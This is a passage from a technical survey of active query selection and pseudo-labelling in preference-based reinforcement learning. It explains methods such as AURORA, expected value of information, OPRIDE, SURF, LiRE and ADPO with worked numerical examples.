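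The second query bound quadruples whenever the gap halves, and it can be very large to begin with. With ten actions, an eluder dimension of 10 and a gap of 0.1, A³d²/Δ² is 10 million before accounting for β. In a run with fewer than 10 million decisions, the guarantee does not rule out a query at every decision.

The threshold β causes a further problem for a learner with a small query budget. With the linear link, a million decisions and 95 per cent confidence, β is more than 2,400. One query adds at most 4 to a function's total, so AURORA cannot discard any function in its first 600 queries.

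Sekhari and colleagues show that the dependence on the gap is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret never exceeds the order of √(AT). In some problem with a gap Δ of √(A/T), such an algorithm must make a number of queries proportional to A/Δ², and therefore to T. With four actions and a million decisions, that gap is 0.002, and under the linear link 50.1 per cent of answers favour the better action. Choosing the worse action adds only 0.002 to the regret each time, but over a million decisions the total reaches 2,000, which is √(AT). A learner that can accept higher regret may need fewer queries.

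Close decisions matter less when there are only a few of them. Another theorem drops the assumption of a smallest gap and instead counts the decisions in which the gap is at most some small number ε. The query bound then grows with the square of that count, plus a term that depends on 1/ε². AURORA does not require ε as an input.

For tasks with several steps, Sekhari and colleagues run a separate copy of AURORA for each step, which multiplies the query bound by the number of steps. This is the version that can surpass its expert. They report no experiments and leave practical versions to future work. No one can list every neural network consistent with the answers, so a practical version would have to approximate the set of consistent networks.

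### The expected value of an answer

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) calculate the value of each query and ask only if it is high enough. Their robot has already learned Q-values for every task in a library but doesn't know which task the person wants, so it keeps a probability for each one. Without a query, it takes the action with the highest Q-value averaged over the tasks.

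At each step, the robot considers a number of possible pairs. For each pair, it uses the Bradley–Terry model to work out how likely each answer is, and it updates its task probabilities as if it had received that answer. The expected value of information is then

EVOI(a, b) = P(a) × best(a) + P(b) × best(b) − best(now)

P(a) is the probability that the person picks a, best(a) is the highest average Q-value after that answer, and best(now) is the highest before asking. The robot asks the most valuable query if its value exceeds a threshold.

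Suppose a car does not know whether its passenger is hurried or cautious, and both are equally likely. The table shows three pairs of actions it might ask about in different situations:

| Q-values if hurried | Q-values if cautious | Chance of picking the first action | Information about the passenger | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 0 and 6 | 50% | 0.97 bits | 3.0 |
| 5.1 and 4.9 | 4.9 and 5.1 | 50% | 0.007 bits | 0.01 |
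| 10 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 98% | 0.02 bits | 0 |

The car can't predict the answer to either of the first two queries, yet the first is worth about 300 times as much. In the second, the two actions are almost equally good for both kinds of passenger, so the answer reveals little and the choice hardly matters. In the last row, the first action is better for both kinds of passenger, so no answer would change what the car does, even though that action could be worth either 10 or 4.

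Many methods maximise mutual information, shown in the fourth column, instead of expected value. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which compares trajectories, selects the query whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In the table, that rule would correctly choose the first query but rank the worthless third query above the second.

The formula that Myers and colleagues print does not match their description of it. The printed formula finds the best action separately for each task before averaging. This gives every query a value of exactly zero, because the updated probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, equal the original ones. Their experiments used positive thresholds and still produced queries, so the code presumably calculates the version given here.

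Even this version makes two approximations. It treats each query as the last, so it ignores how later answers could help. It also averages Q-values that assume the robot will follow the right policy for the task from then on, which is too optimistic if the robot still doesn't know the task. Myers and colleagues suggest that these errors partly cancel, since the robot can ask again when the tasks require different actions, but they have no proof.

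### Tests on grids, roads and a robot arm

In the first test by Myers and colleagues, an agent had to find a hidden goal on a grid with walls and lava, and a simulated expert answered its queries. With a suitable threshold, the agent scored above 0.5 after 5 to 10 queries in all the layouts. They compared it with an agent that asked at random times and one that asked when it was uncertain about the value of its best action. The second did worse than the first. Every goal was reachable, so the Q-values were similar wherever the goal was, and uncertainty about them was a poor indicator of when a turn mattered. Its rule for asking was also deterministic, so the agent could reach a place where it needed an answer and never ask.

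The second test used a simulated car on a crowded motorway, with five actions such as changing lane or slowing down. After trials with simulated experts, 22 people answered the car's queries over five drives with each method:

| | Expected value | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
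| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |

Myers and colleagues had tuned the methods in simulation to ask similar numbers of questions, and the reduction of half a query compared with random asking is within sampling error. The speeds are better evidence, because the car came closer to what people wanted after about the same number of answers. The uncertainty rule wasted most of its queries by repeating the previous question. In simulation, Myers and colleagues also varied how readily each method asked, and the expected-value rule scored higher for a given number of queries.

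In the third test, a real robot arm pushed a cup to a target position on a table. A simulated expert that knew the target answered the queries, but Myers and colleagues don't say how many it answered. They used only starting positions where the method had succeeded in simulation, so the test mainly shows that the policies worked on a physical arm.

A few answers can be enough here because the robot has learned every task in advance and only has to identify the right one. Offline learners such as OAP lack this advantage. Their Q-values may be badly wrong for the very actions they would ask about, and an expected value calculated from them would then be wrong too.

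### Why a better reward model may not help the policy

Methods that fit a reward model often ask about the pairs on which several copies of the model disagree most. In practice, this often does little better than choosing pairs at random, even though it should improve the model quickly. One reason, reported in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is that the selected pairs often show behaviour that the current policy never produces, so the answers correct the reward model for states the agent does not visit.

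Hu and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. The expert compared segments of trajectories, not single actions. Segments chosen at random or by the disagreement rule were often far from the agent's current path. When they picked segments at random from recent trajectories, the agent learned much faster, although the reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

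The full method, QPA, usually draws its queries from the ten most recent trajectories. It also uses recent experience for half of the data in its Q-value updates, and it cuts each judged segment into shorter ones to get more training examples. With a program as the expert and the same number of queries, QPA clearly beat two earlier methods on all six walking, running and standing tasks. One of those, SURF, combines disagreement-based queries with pseudo-labels.

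Asking only about recent behaviour could prevent the learner from finding out about much better behaviour. Hu and colleagues therefore tried drawing 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the agent's whole history, and performance fell. They argue that old trajectories contain high-reward behaviour only by chance, so these queries are often wasted. They tested tasks in which an agent can improve its movements gradually, so the result is weaker evidence for tasks in which success requires a completely different approach.

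OAP and CQ2L partly avoid this misalignment because one of the two actions always comes from the current policy. But the state comes from the dataset, and the policy may never reach it. For example, if the policy would treat every patient early enough to prevent organ failure, an answer about a patient with organ failure does little to improve the policy, even if its action is far from the recorded one.

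The length of a query can matter more than how the learner chooses it. *LEMUR* (2026) compared asking about random segments with asking about the most uncertain ones from a pool ten times as large. Choosing uncertain segments helped only modestly, and segment length made a bigger difference. A learner that asks about single actions cannot make its queries longer, so it depends more on choosing them well.

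### Asking when progress stalls

A learner can also use its own performance to decide when to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule called SPARQ, under which the learner asks if performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It then waits before asking again, and stops when the query budget runs out. The expert replies with an action for the robot to take rather than comparing two actions.

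They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube:

| Rule | Success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ and random asking both halved the number of queries compared with always asking. With a small penalty subtracted for each query, the average return was 192.4 for SPARQ and 196.6 for random asking. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute SPARQ's lack of advantage to the simplicity of the task, in which help is about equally useful at many moments. They expect SPARQ to have an advantage on harder tasks but did not test any.

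Lack of progress suggests when to ask, but not which pair of actions is responsible. The rule is also hard to use in offline learning, since the learner cannot run its policy to see whether performance has stalled. Its own value estimates may keep rising while the policy gets worse.

### Choosing a batch in advance

The methods so far mostly wait for one answer before choosing the next query. If several people are available, asking a batch of questions at once is quicker, but the learner then has to avoid near-duplicate questions.

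Optimal experimental design offers a way to do this. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to comparisons of trajectories. They describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as speed and energy use, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If x is the difference in features between two trajectories, a query about them adds xxᵀ to a matrix V. The determinant of V measures how precisely the queries pin down the weights. The algorithm repeatedly picks the pair that increases it most:

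det(V + xxᵀ) = det(V) × (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x)

Suppose there are two features and V starts as the identity matrix, with a determinant of 1. Asking about a pair that differs by 2 in only the first feature raises the determinant to 5. Asking about the same pair again raises it to 9, while asking instead about a pair that differs by 2 in only the second feature raises it to 25. The determinant doesn't depend on the expert's answers, so the algorithm can choose the whole batch before the expert answers any questions.

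The batched version collects candidate pairs until having the expert judge them all would increase V by a set factor. It then picks queries one at a time until they provide as much information, by this measure, as judging every pair once. The number of batches grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, and the regret bound is only a constant factor worse. In a simulated pole-balancing task with synthetic preferences, this version performed best and used far fewer queries than versions that asked about every pair.

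The measure does not account for how predictable an answer is. If the first feature has a weight of 3, a pair that differs by 2 in that feature differs by 6 in reward, and the answer is almost certain. A pair that differs by only 0.5 would give nearly four times as much information about the weight, yet the measure ranks the first pair higher. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues accept this because updating V takes much less computation than updating a matrix that takes the logistic curve into account.

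*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) selects pairs of trajectories for both uncertainty and variety. With 20 pairs selected this way, its method produced a controller about as good as one trained on 280 pairs.

### Ten queries per task

The smallest budget in recent offline work is that of Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, who allow ten queries per task. The expert compares trajectory segments of 50 steps. OPRIDE trains several reward models on the answers so far, learns a value function from each, and looks for two segments on which a pair of value functions, V₁ and V₂, disagree most about the comparison. It maximises

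|[V₁(first) − V₂(first)] − [V₁(second) − V₂(second)]|

If V₁ assigns the segments values of 8 and 3 while V₂ assigns them 2 and 6, the result is |(8 − 2) − (3 − 6)| = |6 − (−3)| = 9. V₁ rates the first segment much higher than the second, and V₂ rates the second higher, so an answer will be evidence against one of them. If V₁ gives 8 and 7 and V₂ gives 2 and 1, the result is 0. The functions assign different values to both segments but predict the same answer.

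With ten queries each, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and the next best method averaged 57.0. On AntMaze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 against 52.8, a difference within the variation between runs.

A separate test on seven Meta-World tasks measured how much the choice of queries contributed. With the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the average score was 58 with random queries, 57 with queries chosen by disagreement between reward models, and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. Most of the gain over random queries came from two tasks. The score rose from 14 to 79 on inserting a peg and from 29 to 79 on sweeping an object. These results support Hu and colleagues' argument that disagreement about rewards is a poor guide to choosing queries, and suggest that disagreement about long-run value is a better one.

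The dataset already contains a lot of useful behaviour, so a learner can score well without learning much from the ten answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues also trained the same offline algorithm with every reward set to zero. It averaged 37 on another set of seven tasks, against 60 for OPRIDE. On the task of pushing an object, it scored 57.5 with no rewards and 59.1 with OPRIDE. The four rival methods scored between 1.8 and 30.7 on that task, so using their ten answers gave worse results than using no rewards. On sweeping, by contrast, the answers raised the score from 29 to 79.

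### Choosing pairs of replies from language models

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) use comparisons between replies to the same prompt, which are action comparisons if each reply counts as one action. Since a language model can easily generate extra replies, they generate many per prompt and choose which pairs to send to people before anyone has judged any of the replies.

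Their criterion takes into account how the answers will affect the final policy. They prove that the policy's expected shortfall from the best achievable one is at most a constant times

trace(I × Σ⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of answers. The matrix Σ describes how well the chosen pairs measure each of the model's parameters, and I describes how strongly each parameter affects the policy. (If Σ has no inverse, they use a generalised one.) They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other way of learning from the same pairs can do much better.

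Suppose a model has two parameters and each query measures only one of them. By this measure, the first parameter affects the policy 100 times as strongly as the second, so I = diag(1, 0.01). With an equal split of the queries, the trace is 1/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 2.02. Using 91 per cent of the queries on the first parameter lowers it to 1.21, so the learner can reach the same bound with 40 per cent fewer answers. The determinant rule would split the queries equally because it doesn't account for how the parameters affect the policy.

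The best choice of pairs depends on the parameters the learner is trying to find, so Han and colleagues use the original model's parameters instead. They prove that this works well if training does not change the model much. In a simulation with 16 replies to each of 200 prompts, their rule's shortfall was 4 to 44 per cent smaller than that of Dope, another design-based method, and 58 to 61 per cent smaller than that of a version of ActiveDPO that chose all its pairs in one batch. Choosing the replies that the original model was most likely to produce worked badly.

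They also trained real language models. With 175 comparisons of film reviews, selected pairs gave a better balance between positive sentiment and staying close to the original model than arbitrary pairs did. In a larger test on dialogue, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from a set of 160,800, and GPT-4.1 judged the resulting replies. The selected pairs again did better than arbitrary ones. However, neither test included rival selection rules, and the dialogue test used a large number of comparisons.

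*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for modern language models. It tested a rule that first picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then filters the pairs by the difference in their estimated rewards. With the same number of comparisons, random choice was hard to improve on. This may be because a well-trained model already produces varied and relevant replies, so a random pair is often informative enough.

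## Extending a few answers to many unjudged pairs

The expert never judges most pairs of actions, even when the learner chooses its queries carefully. A model can infer the missing answers, which are called pseudo-labels. Suppose the doctor prefers the drug to the fluid for a 70-year-old with falling blood pressure. The model may infer the same preference for a 72-year-old with similar test results, and the learner can then train on that answer as if the doctor had given it.

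Pseudo-labelling assumes that similar actions in similar states get similar answers, which fails wherever the best action changes abruptly. For example, a driver can turn off one metre before a junction but not one metre past it, although the two states look almost the same. Pseudo-labelling also needs some real answers to start from, whereas DFA took its preferences from the agent's own Q-values.

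### OAP's ranker

Yang and colleagues produce OAP's pseudo-labels with RankNet, a 2005 method for learning a ranking from pairs. A small neural network scores every action in every state, and RankNet predicts the expert's answers from the Bradley–Terry model with these scores in place of Q-values. As in DFA, the loss for each answer is −log of the predicted probability of the expert's choice. Suppose the dataset action has a score of 0.5 and the policy action a score of 1.7. The predicted probability that the expert prefers the dataset action is then 23 per cent. The loss is 0.26 if the expert prefers the policy action and 1.46 if the expert prefers the dataset action. In the second case, training moves the two scores towards each other.

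After each batch of 10,000 answers, OAP retrains the ranker on all the answers so far. In every state without an answer, it then sets the policy's new target to whichever of the two actions scores higher, however small the difference. On a dataset of a million steps, the first batch produces 990,000 pseudo-labels, or 99 for every real answer. By the tenth batch, the ratio has fallen to nine to one.

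The ranker trains only on real answers, including old ones about actions the policy no longer takes. The old answers stay valid because the simulated expert compares actions by fixed Q-values.

### What the pseudo-labels contributed

Yang and colleagues tested the ranker on the 12 Gym datasets. They compared OAP with a version that made the same 100,000 queries but had no pseudo-labels, and with another that could query the expert about every state. (In their table, the column headed "w/ RN" is the version without the ranker.) Most of the difference came from a few datasets:

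| Dataset | Offline training | 100,000 queries, no ranker | 100,000 queries and ranker | Unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 57.2 | 31.6 | 98.5 | 101.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 55.8 | 45.9 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 44.9 | 28.4 | 53.4 | 51.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 110.9 | 111.0 | 111.1 | 109.4 |
| Average of all 12 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 64.9 | 66.7 |

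With pseudo-labels, OAP came within two points of the version with unlimited queries, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in each average, which is more than three points. The ranker added 14 points, about three quarters of which came from the first three datasets in the table.

More surprisingly, 100,000 answers without the ranker gave a worse policy than no answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that 100,000 queries are not enough, but that doesn't explain why good answers did harm. The policy may have overshot, as described earlier, moving past the preferred action to one that nobody has judged. An expert with unlimited time can judge the new action in the next round, and the ranker can at least update the targets in similar states. Without either, the old answer stays in use, because OAP prioritizes states that haven't been queried. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

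The paper also does not report how often the ranker agreed with the expert, and it does not repeat the test on AntMaze, where OAP gained most. The Gym scores show that the pseudo-labels were useful on average, but many of them could still have been wrong.

### When a pseudo-label is worth using

In OAP, a pseudo-label makes a difference only when it moves the target away from the dataset action. Let p be the probability that the policy action really is better. If the move is right, the learner gains g, and if it is wrong, the learner loses c. The expected gain is

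pg − (1 − p)c

which is positive when

p > c / (g + c)

A pseudo-label is worth using at any confidence above 50 per cent if a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, but the threshold rises to 80 per cent if a wrong label does four times as much harm. In the second case, if each right label gives a benefit of g, ten pseudo-labels at 70 per cent confidence have an expected gain of 7g from the right ones and an expected loss of 3 × 4g = 12g from the wrong ones, so the learner would do better without them.

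OAP has no confidence threshold, which amounts to assuming that c equals g. In offline learning, c is often larger, because a wrong move can lead the policy to out-of-distribution actions whose values are badly overestimated.

The same reasoning shows which real answers are most valuable. If the expert is always right, asking about a pair gains pg on average, because the learner moves the target only when it should. Without asking, the learner gains pg − (1 − p)c on average if p is above the threshold, and nothing if it is below. The benefit of asking is therefore the smaller of pg and (1 − p)c. When a mistake loses four times as much as a correct move gains, this benefit is 0.5g at 50 per cent confidence, 0.8g at 80 per cent and 0.2g at 95 per cent. The learner should concentrate on pairs near 80 per cent, even though answers are harder to predict for pairs at 50 per cent. This calculation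 leaves out what the ranker learns about other pairs from each answer.

### Why a ranker's confidence can mislead

The threshold works only if the ranker is calibrated, meaning that the expert agrees with about 80 per cent of the labels the ranker gives 80 per cent confidence. OAP's ranker would probably be overconfident. The simulated expert never contradicts itself, so every training answer has a target of exactly 0 or 1, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Suppose a correct label gains g and a wrong one loses 4g. If labels given 95 per cent confidence are right only 75 per cent of the time, each one loses 0.25g on average.

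A learner can check calibration by keeping some real answers out of the ranker's training. If it holds back 200 answers with a stated confidence of about 80 per cent, it can measure their true accuracy to within about 5.5 percentage points. Those 200 would be a tiny share of OAP's 100,000 answers, but OPRIDE's budget of ten is too small to hold any back.

A ranker that is calibrated on average can still make the same mistake on every state of one type. Suppose two sets of labels for 1,000 patients are each 80 per cent accurate. In the first, the 200 errors fall at random, so a policy can still learn the right treatment from the correct labels of similar patients. In the second, the errors are the 200 patients with kidney failure, so the policy has no correct labels for this group and learns the wrong treatment for all of them. A ranker tends to make the second kind of error because it applies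 the same rule to every patient of the same type. Its accuracy within each type of state therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

OAP's choice of queries makes this harder to detect. The ranker trains on pairs whose actions are far apart, then labels pairs whose actions are closer together. Suppose the best dose is 5 milligrams and a dose's value falls with the square of its distance from 5. An expert who compares 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and 2 with 7 prefers the higher dose every time. A ranker could fit all three answers with the rule that a higher dose is always better. It would then wrongly prefer 7 to 6.

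Mistakes about close pairs do less immediate harm because they move the target only a short way, but they can build up over several rounds. Testing the ranker on held-out answers about distant pairs would not reveal these mistakes. A simple remedy would be to ask people about some pairs chosen at random, and use their answers to train the ranker on close pairs and measure its accuracy on them.

### Confidence thresholds and cropped segments

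Most research on pseudo-labels for preferences concerns trajectories. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two sources of extra training data to PEBBLE, an algorithm that fits a reward model to comparisons of short segments and trains a policy on the fitted rewards.

The first technique is pseudo-labeling with a confidence threshold. The reward model predicts which of two unjudged segments the expert would prefer, and SURF uses the prediction as a label only if its probability exceeds 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. The reward model then trains on these labels alongside the real ones. Because it learns from its own predictions, unlike OAP's ranker, a confident mistake can reinforce itself.

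The predicted probabilities are probably too high, which would explain a threshold as strict as 0.99. With accurate probabilities, that threshold would make sense if a wrong label did 99 times as much harm as a right label did good. Park and colleagues tried four thresholds on a walking task and found little difference among 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999, while 0.95 did worse.

These thresholds would not carry over to single actions. SURF limits the predicted reward of each step to between −1 and 1. Over a segment of 50 steps, small differences add up, and the model can easily reach 99 per cent confidence. With the same reward model, the predicted rewards of two single actions can differ by at most 2, which gives a probability of at most 88 per cent, so a threshold of 0.99 would reject every pseudo-label.

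The second source is cropping. If the expert prefers one 60-step segment to another, SURF cuts a piece from each, for example steps 5 to 54 of the first and steps 9 to 58 of the second, and assumes the same preference holds between the pieces. The pieces must be equally long because the model adds up the rewards in each.

A single action can't be cropped, so the nearest equivalent is to alter the state slightly and keep the human's answer. Park and colleagues tried two such changes on segments from the walking task. Multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 improved the results, though less than cropping did, and adding random noise made them worse.

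A program answered all the queries. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 answers to match an agent trained on the true rewards, whereas PEBBLE needed 2,500. On the walking task, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and combining them worked better than either alone. The advantage was largest with only 50 or 100 queries. This is encouraging for cases where few answers are available, but a reward model trained on so few has the least evidence to support its confidence.

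### Learning from unjudged behaviour without inferring answers

A pseudo-label records only which option is better, not the predicted rewards it was based on. In *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023) criticise SURF for this and instead train the reward model directly on unjudged trajectories by adding two terms to the usual loss.

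The first approach assumes that the expert would prefer any unjudged trajectory. It moves the trajectory's predicted rewards towards those of trajectories the expert preferred and away from those of trajectories the expert rejected. This assumption is false for much of what an agent does early in training, when it mostly falls over.

The second term needs no assumption about the expert. The reward model is a neural network that represents each state internally as a list of numbers, and Verma and colleagues train it so that the distance between two lists reflects how many steps the agent took to get from one state to the other. States a few steps apart then get similar representations, so an answer about one affects the other more. For action preferences, this could help an answer spread to neighbouring states, but it would also spread the answer across a junction, where one step changes which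 action is right.

With a simulated expert answering up to 1,000 queries, the combined method reached a return of about 980 on a four-legged walking task, while PEBBLE reached about 400. The combined method did as well as an agent given the true rewards, and each term on its own also beat PEBBLE. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, with up to 10,000 queries, the method succeeded almost every time, compared with about 75 per cent in SURF's published results. Verma and colleagues tested only these two tasks and did not rerun SURF.

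Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, make the opposite assumption about unjudged behaviour. They collect 50,000 steps from a policy that acts at random, label each step with the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model on these labels before asking any queries. The agent then practises briefly so that the first queries concern new behaviour rather than the random movements already labelled as bad.

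They added this procedure to four preference-based algorithms, including SURF, on nine tasks with a simulated teacher. It significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations, and did no significant harm in any. The labels contain errors, but these are small because random movement rarely earns much reward on these tasks. Verma and colleagues' assumption is harder to justify because it covers both good and bad trajectories.

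A comparable assumption for action preferences would be that the dataset action beats a random action in the same state. This would usually be true if the data came from a competent doctor or driver, and the ranker could learn from millions of comparisons that no human had to judge. If the data came from a random policy, the labels would be right only half the time. Even good labels of this kind would mostly cover easy pairs and give little evidence about whether the policy has found a better action than the one in the dataset.

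### Inferring answers by transitivity

If the expert prefers a to b and b to c, a learner can infer a preference for a over c without asking. A complete ranking of k items therefore contains k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) use this in a method called SeqRank, which compares each new trajectory with one already used, so that successive answers form chains. They report that the better of SeqRank's two versions improved the average reward on movement tasks by 29 per cent and the average success rate on robot-arm tasks by 25 per cent over independent pairs.

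The chains in SeqRank are short. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, build longer rankings with a method called LiRE:

1. Start a list with one trajectory.
2. Compare a new trajectory with the one in the middle of the list.
3. If the expert prefers the new one, repeat the comparison in the upper half. If not, repeat it in the lower half. If the two are equally good, put them in the same group.
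4. When the new trajectory has a place, draw another and return to step 2.

Without ties, ranking 16 trajectories this way takes at most 49 answers and yields 120 comparisons, or 2.4 per answer. Ranking 100 takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 comparisons, or 8.6 per answer. Choi and colleagues used 100 answers for each list, and ties shortened the search. They obtained 11.3 comparisons per answer, compared with 2.2 for SeqRank.

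The drawback is that 500 answers cover only about 240 trajectories with LiRE, rather than the 1,000 they cover with independent pairs. Even so, on eight Meta-World tasks with a simulated expert, LiRE succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average with 500 answers, compared with 62 per cent for SeqRank.

LiRE also changes the preference model by replacing the exponentials of predicted rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the rewards themselves. Choi and colleagues made the same change to SeqRank for that comparison, and they also tested the effect of the lists separately from that of the new formula. On a lever-pulling task, the success rate with the new formula was 70 per cent using independent pairs and 96 per cent using lists. On a dial-turning task, the lists raised it only from 77 to 79 per cent.

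One wrong answer can produce many wrong inferences. Suppose a list ranks 15 trajectories, and the expert mistakenly judges a new one worse than the eighth when it is better than all of them. The method then searches only the lower half, so it places the new trajectory below at least eight others, and at least seven of those errors are inferred from the expert's one mistake. Even so, when Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30 per cent of the answers at random, LiRE's performance fell less than that of learning from independent pairs.

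Inferring preferences by transitivity can give wrong answers even when nobody makes a random mistake. *REBEL* (2024) notes that cycles are well known to arise when a method combines the preferences of different groups, or when people judge different pairs by different features. Suppose one doctor ranks three treatments a, b, c, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, and two prefer b to c. A learner that infers a preference for a over c is wrong, because two doctors prefer c to a. The risk also rises sharply with the number of options, which is when transitivity would save the most queries.

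People can also rank several options in one query. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), an algorithm that used a full ranking of three options did as well as one that used only the best choice out of five. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) reports that earlier theoretical guarantees for learning from rankings were no better than those for pairs and could be worse. Comparisons inferred from the same answers are not independent evidence.

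The main limitation for action preferences is that the expert compares actions only within one state. Ranking five treatments for a patient by LiRE's method takes up to eight answers and yields ten comparisons, which saves few questions, and all ten comparisons concern the same patient. A learner that asks only one question in each of 100,000 states cannot infer any further comparisons by transitivity.

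OAP couldn't form chains of comparisons even if it returned to a state, because it always compares the current policy action with the dataset action. If the expert prefers 0.8 to the dataset action 0.2 in one round and 0.9 to 0.2 in a later one, these answers don't determine whether 0.9 is better than 0.8. Comparing each new policy action with the previously preferred action would link the answers. Transitivity is more promising for language models, which can produce many replies to a single prompt.

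### Pseudo-labels for easy pairs, queries for the rest

SURF discards pairs for which its model's predictions have low confidence. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, send such pairs to the expert instead. Their algorithm, ADPO, uses comparisons between replies to the same prompt, so it works with action preferences if each reply counts as one action.

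ADPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO gives each reply a score based on how much more likely the reply has become during training:

score = β × [log(current probability) − log(original probability)]

where β is a constant. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a predicted preference. If the difference is larger than a threshold, ADPO trains on the prediction. Otherwise, it makes a query. (The printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text and the query counts fit this version.)

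The main experiments use a threshold of 1.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 82 per cent. By the earlier formula, this threshold is right if a wrong label does about 4.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. At the start of training, every reply has a score of zero, so ADPO queries every pair. As the model changes, the differences between scores grow and ADPO queries less often. The confidence therefore depends partly on how far training has gone, and it is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

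Ji and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 62,000 pairs of replies and measured its average score on six standard tests:

| Method | Queries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 57.3 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.7 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.4 to 58.5 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.0 |

ADPO did slightly better than DPO with about half the queries. But DPO's score fell by less than 0.1 points when it stopped after 35,700 queries, so most of the reduction in queries was possible without pseudo-labels. Adding pseudo-labels to ADPO raised its score by about half a point.

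Even that gain came mainly from one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ADPO scored 45.5 on it and DPO 41.9. On the other five tests taken together, ADPO was about 0.3 points worse. In the abstract of the published 2025 version, Ji and colleagues say only that ADPO matches DPO, which is a fair summary.

They also tried lowering the threshold to 1.0, a confidence of 73 per cent, which halved the number of queries to 16,000. The average fell to 58.1, and the score on a test of school mathematics fell to 20.4, well below the original model's 27.9. The lower threshold evidently let in labels that seriously hurt performance on some tasks, though most of this harm was not visible in the average.

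Ji and colleagues' theory covers a related algorithm that skips easy pairs without labelling them. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the number of queries the algorithm needs grows with d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap. Sekhari and colleagues' bound is also multiplied by the cube of the number of actions. With ten actions, ten features and a gap of 0.1, that extra factor raises the bound from 10,000 queries to 10 million, before constants. But the algorithm has to know the gap in advance, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not extend to ADPO.

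### Language models as labellers

A language model can compare two options without seeing any of the expert's answers. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe segments of a robot arm's movement in text, mainly as lists of coordinates, and ask GPT-4o-mini which segment is better. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, much weaker than current ones.

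At first it agreed with a scripted teacher, a program that compares the true rewards, on only 58 per cent of pairs in a button-pressing task. Early in training, both segments in a pair usually show failed attempts. The arm may drift upwards in one and move away to the left in the other, and the text gives little reason to prefer either.

Tu and colleagues then asked the language model about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and discarded pairs that got conflicting answers. Agreement rose to 65 per cent. They also asked the model to write an imaginary trajectory that would do better than the preferred one, and added it to the training data as the winner. This trajectory didn't need to be physically possible because it was used only to train the reward model. As the policy improved, the segments became easier to judge, and agreement rose to 72 per cent.

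Reversing the order removes answers that depend on which option comes first, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes in both orders. Without this check, 63 per cent of the full method's labels for the button task were right. If errors in the two orders were independent, 47 per cent of pairs would have produced conflicting answers. With the check, Tu and colleagues discarded 37 per cent, which suggests that the model often repeated the same mistake.

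By the earlier formula, labels that are 72 per cent accurate are worth using only if the harm from a wrong label is less than 2.6 times the benefit of a right one. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the scripted teacher always picks a winner, even when two segments are nearly equal.

Despite the errors, the full method did about as well as PEBBLE with the scripted teacher across eight Meta-World tasks, with 2,000 queries per run, though it learned more slowly on some. Removing the imaginary trajectories hurt performance most, sharply reducing success. Training on them alone progressed quickly at first but often became unstable later. The larger GPT-4o labelled more accurately and declared ties more often, but cost about 20 times as much.

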